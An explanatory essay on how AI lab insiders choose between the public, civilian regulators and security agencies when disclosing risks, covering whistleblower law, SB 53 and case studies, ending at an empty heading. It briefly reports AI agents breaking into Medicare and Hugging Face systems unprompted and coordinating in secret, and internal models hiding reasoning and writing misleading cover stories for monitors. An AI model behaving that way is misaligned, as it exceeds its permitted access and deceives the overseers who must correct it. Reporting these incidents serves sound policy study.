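# Choosing between the public, civilian regulators and security agencies when disclosing AI risks

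## What insiders know and whom they can tell

Disclosing an AI risk means telling someone outside an AI laboratory about a danger found inside it. The laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. An insider is anyone with non-public knowledge of such a company: a current or former employee, a contractor, or an outside evaluator the company allows to test its models. Insiders who doubt that the company will deal with a danger can take it to the public, a civilian regulator or a security agency. These recipients differ considerably in what they can do with the information, and the choice is hard to reverse because published information cannot be made secret again.

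### Why insiders see risks first

AI laboratories use their models internally before they sell them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have had such a period of internal use, and some models are never released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why outsiders learn so little about this stage. Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Outsiders get no such signals from a model used only inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data, but AI laboratories have no equivalent.

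The internal versions may also be riskier. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research, and may let internal systems change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources disagreed about whether the problem has a technical fix, so the article is better evidence of what insiders worry about than of how dangerous the models are.

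Insiders have a head start, but even they may not notice an incident when it happens. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending when it broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs, and wrote to the Australian government on September 10. So perhaps nobody knew about the breach for some weeks, and only insiders knew during the four weeks before the government was told.

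Outsiders tend to learn about a risk when it harms them, so an insider's knowledge is most useful before that happens. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) recalls that OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI disclosed its involvement only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

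In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organization at fault, and between 57 and 67 percent of them faced retaliation, meaning dismissal or some other penalty for reporting. These 30 cases cannot represent all reports, because a problem that a manager quietly fixes leaves little record. Still, the figures help explain why insiders care whom the law lets them tell without punishment.

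### Three recipients

Insiders usually report inside the company first, to a manager, a safety team or the board. Colleagues can check the facts quickly, and the company has a reason to act early. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that an internal fix spares the company the expense and reputational damage of a public dispute. Insiders turn to outside recipients when internal reporting fails, or when the people who would receive the report are themselves the problem.

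Wilson and colleagues sort recipients of disclosures into the employer, government bodies and the public. For AI, it helps to divide government bodies into civilian regulators and security agencies, because a consumer-protection office and an intelligence service have little in common.

The public, which includes journalists, researchers, customers, investors and voters, can apply pressure. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make real improvements once a problem with a released product becomes visible. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify the harm a technology does, and conclude that policy should often prioritise openness towards them. But the public cannot make a company open its files, and nobody controls public pressure once it starts.

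A civilian regulator is a non-military public body that can receive reports or enforce law, such as a state attorney general or the European Union's AI Office. It can also investigate. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena is a legal demand that a court can enforce, and journalists have no comparable power.

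A regulator can act only on matters that some law covers. In June 2025, Wilson and colleagues wrote that no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. California and New York have since passed laws that, according to Kwon and Casper, require developers to report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

Security agencies are intelligence and defense bodies, and law enforcement when it acts on national security. They can act in secret and with force. An agency may watch a foreign thief without alerting him, disrupt the computers he uses, require software changes on military networks, or arrest someone.

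The clearest recent case came in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, cited private disclosures from AI companies when it called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades. Those disclosures came from companies in regular contact with officials, and a single employee who approached the NSA would probably get a slower hearing.

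### Five kinds of concern

Which recipient suits a disclosure depends largely on what has gone wrong.

Some concerns are about a broken law or a false public statement. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to Wilson and colleagues, they alleged that the company required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that it had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. A regulator suits such complaints because it can enforce an existing rule and check a document against the facts. But a complaint about misleading statements doesn't work against a company that never promised anything about safety, even if its models are dangerous.

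A dangerous model capability may break no rule. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are an example. If the companies had published a working attack, criminals could have studied it before the owners of exposed systems had replaced the vulnerable cryptography. That is a reason to first tell whoever can organize a defense without publicity. The reason doesn't apply when nobody yet depends on what the attack targets. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two new attacks, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in production.

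Accidents, including cases where people lose control of an AI system, need to be reported quickly, both to whoever runs the damaged system and to whoever can look for the same fault elsewhere. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach as a "security vulnerability" by emailing an inbox for public tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to Information Age, staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. The inbox was suitable for reporting a server flaw, but not for reporting that an AI agent had broken into a government system unprompted. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, nearly three months according to Associated Press' *Expressed my disappointment* (2026).

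In cases of theft, or of a security weakness that could allow it, the main target is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Details of such vulnerabilities should go first to the engineers who can fix them. If a foreign intelligence service is already exploiting one, a security agency has the means to respond, while a newspaper story would alert the thief.

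The opposite advice applies when a government customer misuses the model. Suppose an engineer on a defense contract finds that the agency is using the company's model to search citizens' private messages without the legally required warrants. Reporting this to the agency's managers would put the complaint in front of the people it accuses. The engineer would do better to go to someone independent of them: an inspector general (an official inside a government body who investigates complaints about it), a legislative committee, a court or, if those fail, the public.

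Real cases can fall into more than one category. The Medicare breach was an accident, it exposed a weak server, and the delay became a separate grievance. Whoever writes the first message has to decide which of these it is about, and that choice largely determines who reads it.

### Claim, evidence and means

Telling people about a danger can create another one. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways knowledge does harm, supplies the usual term. It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is broad enough that Bostrom includes a firm losing its intellectual property to a rival and a criminal whose location someone may reveal to the police. A company that calls a disclosure hazardous therefore needs to specify who could be harmed.

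A disclosure about AI may contain a claim, evidence and technical means. The claim is the bare statement that a danger exists. The evidence is whatever gives a reader reason to believe it, such as test results, logs or internal messages. The technical means are what someone would need to cause the harm, such as the steps of an attack or the wording that gets past a model's safeguards.

Disclosing the means to cause harm carries the most obvious risk. Bostrom calls this a data hazard, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Disclosing a claim is safer but can still be dangerous. Bostrom uses the term idea hazard for a general idea that is harmful even without the details, because a capable reader can work those out. For example, merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build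 one. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out one potent danger among many known ones, which saves an adversary the search. Trying to keep information secret can also backfire, since a clumsy attempt at suppression suggests to an adversary that the secret is worth having. Bostrom does not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, so his list is not an argument for saying nothing.

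In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI published the claim but withheld the means and the exact dates of discovery. They also gave the public almost no evidence, so readers had to take the companies' word that there was no immediate threat. The week before had shown how badly people cope with claims they cannot check. Caputo and colleagues describe cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how severe the problem was while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

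Evidence of a risk often contains the means to cause harm. The best proof that a cipher is weak is a working attack on it, and a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen contains instructions for making one. Sometimes a summary can describe the risk without including the means. Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level summaries for the public, with sensitive details going to regulators and trusted third parties. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can publish general details of a model's risks without weakening security, especially where other models have already shown the same risk, but that those who can repair a concrete vulnerability should hear of it before everyone else. However, readers of a summary must trust whoever wrote it. Kwon and Casper note this problem in California's law, which requests confidential risk summaries from developers without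 the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them.

### Four properties for comparing recipients

How well a recipient can handle a disclosure depends on its power to act, its ability to judge the evidence, its ability to keep a secret, and its accountability to others.

An agency's power to act can be judged only against a particular danger. The NSA can press the whole country to change its encryption, but misleading statements to investors are outside its remit. The SEC can act on those statements but not on the country's encryption.

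The ability to judge the evidence is scarce. Wilson and colleagues point to a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies. Services Australia took five days after OpenAI's email to confirm the vulnerability in its own server, even with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them.

The public includes most of the world's experts, but they can judge only what they can read. Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had announced and published papers on a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. This attack was unrelated to the weaknesses Anthropic was keeping secret. Caputo and colleagues report that independent cryptographers soon concluded the attack was not practical. Outside experts could not test the secret findings in the same way because they had not seen them.

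It is fairly clear that security agencies can keep a secret best, followed by regulators, and that the public cannot keep one at all. Security agencies have vetted staff, closed networks and criminal penalties for people who leak. Regulators can keep filings confidential, within limits that open-records laws and courts set.

A recipient is answerable if somebody else can question it, overrule it, or punish it for ignoring or misusing a warning. The public knows about the unnoticed Medicare email because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament. If the same warning had gone to an intelligence service, a senator would have found it much harder to get the correspondence published, and even harder to learn that nobody had read the warning.

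## Telling the public

An insider who goes public can talk to a journalist, sign an open letter, post a resignation statement or testify at a public hearing. Whichever they choose, they can't control whether the warning gets attention, whether the company responds or whether politicians take up the matter.

Forms of public disclosure differ mainly in who checks the claim before it spreads. A journalist can ask for documents, look for a second source, ask the company to respond, and keep the insider's name out of print. An open letter needs wording that every signatory accepts, which tends to make it general, though a dozen signatories are harder to dismiss than one. Someone who posts a resignation statement chooses every word, but nobody else has checked the claims. If legislators are willing to hold a hearing, they can question the witness and then the company.

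### Kokotajlo's exit contract

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. The company wanted departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

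The scandal that followed was about the contract rather than any AI model. On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox published the terms, which also forbade former staff to mention that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. Within a week OpenAI had released most former employees from the agreement and promised not to take away their equity.

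No other public disclosure about an AI laboratory has worked so fast, for reasons fairly specific to this case. Anyone could read the contract, so nobody had to trust Kokotajlo or understand machine learning. OpenAI could also fix the problem by sending out letters, and had a motive to, because its current staff would face the same terms when they left. Sayidali and colleagues attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage and say that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. The retreat left him free to speak about the risks that concerned him, but did nothing to address them.

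### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo used that freedom within weeks. On June 4, 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. The 13 argued that the companies knew a great deal about what their systems could do and how weak their safeguards were, had little obligation to share this information, and used broad confidentiality agreements to stop staff from sharing it. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because it protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

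They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

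The last is the boldest, but the signatories limited it by accepting that an employee should try a confidential route first, once an adequate one exists.

The letter revealed no incidents or test results. Readers could check the complaint about contracts, because the Vox articles had just documented it, but they had to take the rest on trust. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. That October, it published its policy on raising concerns.

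Congress moved more slowly. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger even where nobody has broken a law. The signatories had complained of this gap. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act that August. After two years, the letter's main effect on federal law was a set of proposals that other people had also lobbied for.

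### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, with a statement on the social platform X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument more carefully than most coverage did. Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

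The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two current Anthropic researchers then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its research on overseeing models, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

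Politicians and executives responded within days. On September 9 Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Coxon welcomed the essay the next day in an interview with ABC News (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026) and said he had not been hoping for a big response.

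It is hard to say how much of this he caused. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had issued their own warnings only days earlier, and both companies had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into real computer systems. Coxon thought the timing was good. Seven months earlier, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), an Anthropic researcher had announced his departure and an OpenAI researcher had left over ethical concerns in the same week. Nothing comparable followed. An insider planning a public statement should probably assume that the size of the audience will depend on luck.

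Outsiders could check little of what Coxon wrote. Two of his colleagues confirmed under their own names that he had described their beliefs correctly, but sincere belief inside a laboratory is only indirect evidence of danger. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate, so outsiders can't repeat a calculation to check whether it should be 1 percent or 50.

### The New York hearing

On October 5 Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public archive, lists 106 speakers over ten hours.

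The testimony contained more checkable claims than the September posts did. In *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, Gioino (2026) reports Coxon's account that AI now produces most of the companies' code, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". An auditor with access to a company's records could test both claims. Kokotajlo said that the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face had scored reasonably well on alignment tests but still coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out.

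Turner gave the most concrete account. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal. Hassabis passed the proposal to two policy executives who, Turner testified, "never finished evaluating it" before Google signed. Emails could confirm or refute that testimony, but not Turner's estimate that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three. The companies' representatives could not say how big the risk was.

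Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, used the hearing to invite current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially. Her package included a trial scheme of incentives for AI whistleblowers, which WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes as the first in the nation. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the bounties, fines and private lawsuits would together create substantial litigation risk, and that the council should first ask whether New York State's recent AI law had made the bills unnecessary. A city also has limited power over how a company in San Francisco trains a model.

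### Anonymous staff warnings

Unlike Coxon, the employees who spoke to Axios for the article of November 24, 2026, stayed anonymous. According to Mills, they found the internal models difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were arguing about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

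Anonymity lets people talk while they still have access to the facts, and two dozen sources make it unlikely that one aggrieved employee invented the story. But anonymity also leaves readers with no model name, test or date to follow up. Public evidence supported only one claim, that the companies had far stronger models than they sold. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

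Both companies replied by describing steps they had already taken. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Two days later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) noted that the companies were still developing more powerful systems.

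That retelling also shows how a warning can lose precision as it reaches the public. It replaced Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent with a "nonzero chance", which could mean one in a billion.

### What the law protects

In the United States, an employee of a private company who goes to the press usually has no legal protection. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the country has no single federal whistleblower law, that federal protections for private-sector workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of broken laws. These statutes also tend to list who may receive a report, and they seldom include journalists.

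Boeing fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court held that it did not cover disclosures to the media. Grassley's bill follows the same pattern, so it would have protected a warning to Congress but not Coxon's posts.

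An open hearing partly avoids the problem, because the witness speaks to a public body while the public listens. New York's labor law includes elected local councils among the bodies an employee may report to, though it may not help someone who worked in another state. A subpoena also helps, because the witness can tell a former employer that they had to appear.

European law is more generous. Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a person who makes a public disclosure if any one of these conditions holds:

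- The person first reported to a public authority, either directly or after reporting inside the company, and no appropriate action followed in time. The usual limit is three months, which can stretch to six for an authority with good reason.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
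- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

The second condition seems to fit AI well. An employee who believed that a model was about to escape its developers' control could go straight to a newspaper without waiting three months for a reply. But the directive covers only "breaches", meaning violations of EU law in certain fields, and the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within those fields. Coxon accused two companies of recklessness, which is not in itself a violation. If he had worked in Paris, he might have had to tie his warning to a specific duty under EU law for Article 15 to protect him.

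Ganz and Koch (2026) considered whether American legislators should copy this. Their guide to drafting whistleblowing laws, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders. They acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure when danger is urgent or grave, or when nobody addresses wrongdoing. They still advise against protecting it in the US, and the only reason they give is that doing so would be "unprecedented".

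That is a judgement about what American lawmakers will accept, not a claim that public warnings do harm. It is also a little too strong as a description of US law. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights, because the statute for government employees can cover disclosures to the press. No equivalent protects staff at a private laboratory, so the guide is right about the people it is written for. But it also recommends protections that it acknowledges existing statutes don't spell out, such as explicit cover for lost equity, so a lack of precedent evidently isn't always a reason to leave a protection out. The better argument for leaving out public disclosure is that a bill protecting only reports to officials has fewer opponents and would still be a large improvement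 for AI employees.

### The General Electric engineers

AI warnings are too recent for anyone to know which were right, so it helps to look at an older case. On February 2, 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and told the press why. Sixteen days later they testified before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

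They claimed that defects in design, construction and operation together made a serious accident certain, with only the time and place in doubt. They also made more specific claims. Bridenbaugh, for example, had managed a review of the Mark I, a type of containment (the structure that holds in steam and radioactive material during an accident). Tests for a later design had shown that steam rushing into the containment's pool of water would exert forces that the Mark I's designers had not allowed for. He thought the affected plants should shut down until engineers knew that the structure would hold.

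The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already knew about this and had written to the plants' owners in 1975. Its staff defended their handling of the problem and let the reactors run while the studies continued. Those studies confirmed that the safety margins were smaller than intended, and in the early 1980s the commission made the owners strengthen the containments. The engineers had identified a real fault, but the repair resulted from a process that began before they resigned. Their testimony may have made it harder to let that process lapse, though nobody can say how much.

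The political results were also mixed. The three campaigned for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have severely restricted nuclear power, and voters rejected it by about two to one that June. Days before the vote, the state legislature had passed milder laws. One of them barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and that ban lasted for decades. In 1978 Congress gave nuclear workers who report safety problems their first federal protection against retaliation.

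In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck and operators misread the situation. The accident supported the engineers' general warning about human error but not their point about the Mark I, since another company had built the reactor. Reactors with Mark I containments did fail at Fukushima in 2011, but after a tsunami had cut the power needed to cool them. In hindsight, the engineers seem largely right about the specific fault they identified and partly right in their prediction.

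In 1976, supporters of nuclear power dismissed the resignations as a political stunt because all three men belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a spiritual group whose members were campaigning for Proposition 15. Whatever the NRC's engineers thought of the men's motives, they could still calculate whether the containment would hold, because Bridenbaugh had named a component and a force. Coxon's posts contained no claim that anyone could check with a comparable calculation.

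### Can the public use a warning it cannot check?

Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but published them, arguing that Congress and federal agencies needed to know what AI's creators feared. That is a reasonable defense, but Axios also conceded the main objection to telling the public, which is that most readers can judge a warning only by who delivers it.

The objection is weaker when a disclosure includes a document. Voters needed no technical training to understand Kokotajlo's contract, and Mark Klein and Edward Snowden, who exposed US surveillance programs, were hard to dismiss because they had documents. But the document supporting a claim about what a model can do may be a test result that only specialists can understand or that is too dangerous to publish.

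When people judge a warning by who gives it, they argue about that person's motives. Critics told Axios that the companies were exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favor established firms. The accusation fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry. But employees could also have a financial motive. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, and staff who leave may keep shares. Still, announcing that the company has no plan for its central safety problem would be an unlikely way to raise its share price.

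Opponents can also dismiss an alarm without examining it. President Donald Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Companies can exploit an alarm, too. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a New York legislator complains that technology firms have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A chief executive who endorses a warning immediately gets credit for candor and may never have to slow development.

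The best reply to these objections is that nobody can quietly shelve a public warning. An official can ignore a confidential report, and the sender may never learn why nothing happened. In 1976 the NRC had to defend its treatment of the Mark I before a congressional committee, after a year of handling the matter mostly by letter. In 2026 four companies had to send people to testify under oath, and anyone can now download the testimony.

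Publicity is more likely to make a company respond than to make it change what it does. OpenAI gave way over the exit contract because it had little to lose. A laboratory that slowed down would fall behind its competitors, and two months after 100 million people had seen Coxon's warning, both of his former employers were still building stronger models.

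## Telling a civilian regulator

Unlike the press, a regulator may be able to order the company to produce documents and can often offer insiders legal protection from retaliation by their employer. Both depend on the wording of particular statutes, and a warning that falls outside them may get neither.

### Reporting a danger in California

Most people who build the leading American models work in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. Until 2026, it did not protect employees who reported a danger that was legal. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, partly fills that gap. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

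The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies rarely publish how many operations they use. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed this threshold by January 2026. Others have probably passed it since, but an employee at another company may have to ask a colleague whether the law applies.

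Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model gives expert help in making a pathogen, and her managers decide to release it anyway. SB 53 protects her warning only if she is a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester almost certainly qualifies, but other staff can't be sure. LawAI explains that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because some thefts of model weights count as critical safety incidents. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that studies catastrophes, and a court may have to decide which reading is right. Contractors and outside evaluators generally get no protection under either.

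Her concern must also involve a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
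- by committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The pathogen fits the definition, but a model that helps terrorists build conventional bombs does not. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* used that example to criticize an early draft, and the final text has the same gap. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count either, whatever its size. The tester needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, a fairly generous standard. But nobody can confidently predict whether a new kind of accident would hurt 40 people or 60, and LawAI expects this uncertainty to keep some employees quiet.

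California's statute protects a covered employee who takes her warning to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The statute doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper, even if the danger is urgent. California exempts her report from its open-records law, but nothing requires the Attorney General to let her stay anonymous.

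The Attorney General now has a credible report that a company is about to do something dangerous and possibly legal. SB 53 allows the office to pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of such reports. The statute gives the office no power to stop the release, and LawAI concludes that it has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law.

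The tester should therefore check whether OpenAI has broken a promise. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If OpenAI's framework promised certain safeguards before the release of a model like this one, releasing it without them would be illegal, and the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The general whistleblower law would also apply, so any employee could report the violation to any government agency. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are also illegal, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The law's weakness is that companies write their own frameworks and can change a promise if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

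### If the employer retaliates

If the company fires the tester for her report, the state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000. LawAI calls this meagre, and it is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A lawsuit by the tester is a more serious threat. She would have to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would scare her colleagues out of speaking up.

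This shift in the burden of proof matters because employers usually have another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee who must prove the company's motive will often lose even when her suspicion is correct.

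Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The employee may still be identified, since few people may have known the facts and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from looking for the source. LawAI also found that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this internal process, but needs reasonable cause to have a claim against retaliation. Someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause, and is then identified, might have no remedy under SB 53.

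SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but a company can also sue over a disclosed trade secret without relying on a contract. According to LawAI, federal law gives immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover reporting a danger that breaks no law. The tester could reduce her legal risk by describing the test and its result in her first report and leaving out the model's design.

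### What companies must report themselves

Under SB 53, an employee can warn about something that has not happened yet, while the company mostly has to report incidents after they happen. The company sends these reports to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency. That office is not among the recipients to whom a covered employee can take a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

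A critical safety incident, for this purpose, is one of the following:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

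Deadlines differ between jurisdictions. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, sets out California's rules alongside those in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

| Rules | Event | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
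| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

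California's 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police, and not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but it is only required to review companies' reports. LawAI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change anything.

Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But no rule requires a company to tell the state when an employee sees a specific danger that the company has decided to accept, and SB 53 leaves it to covered employees to report that danger.

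### Hugging Face and Medicare

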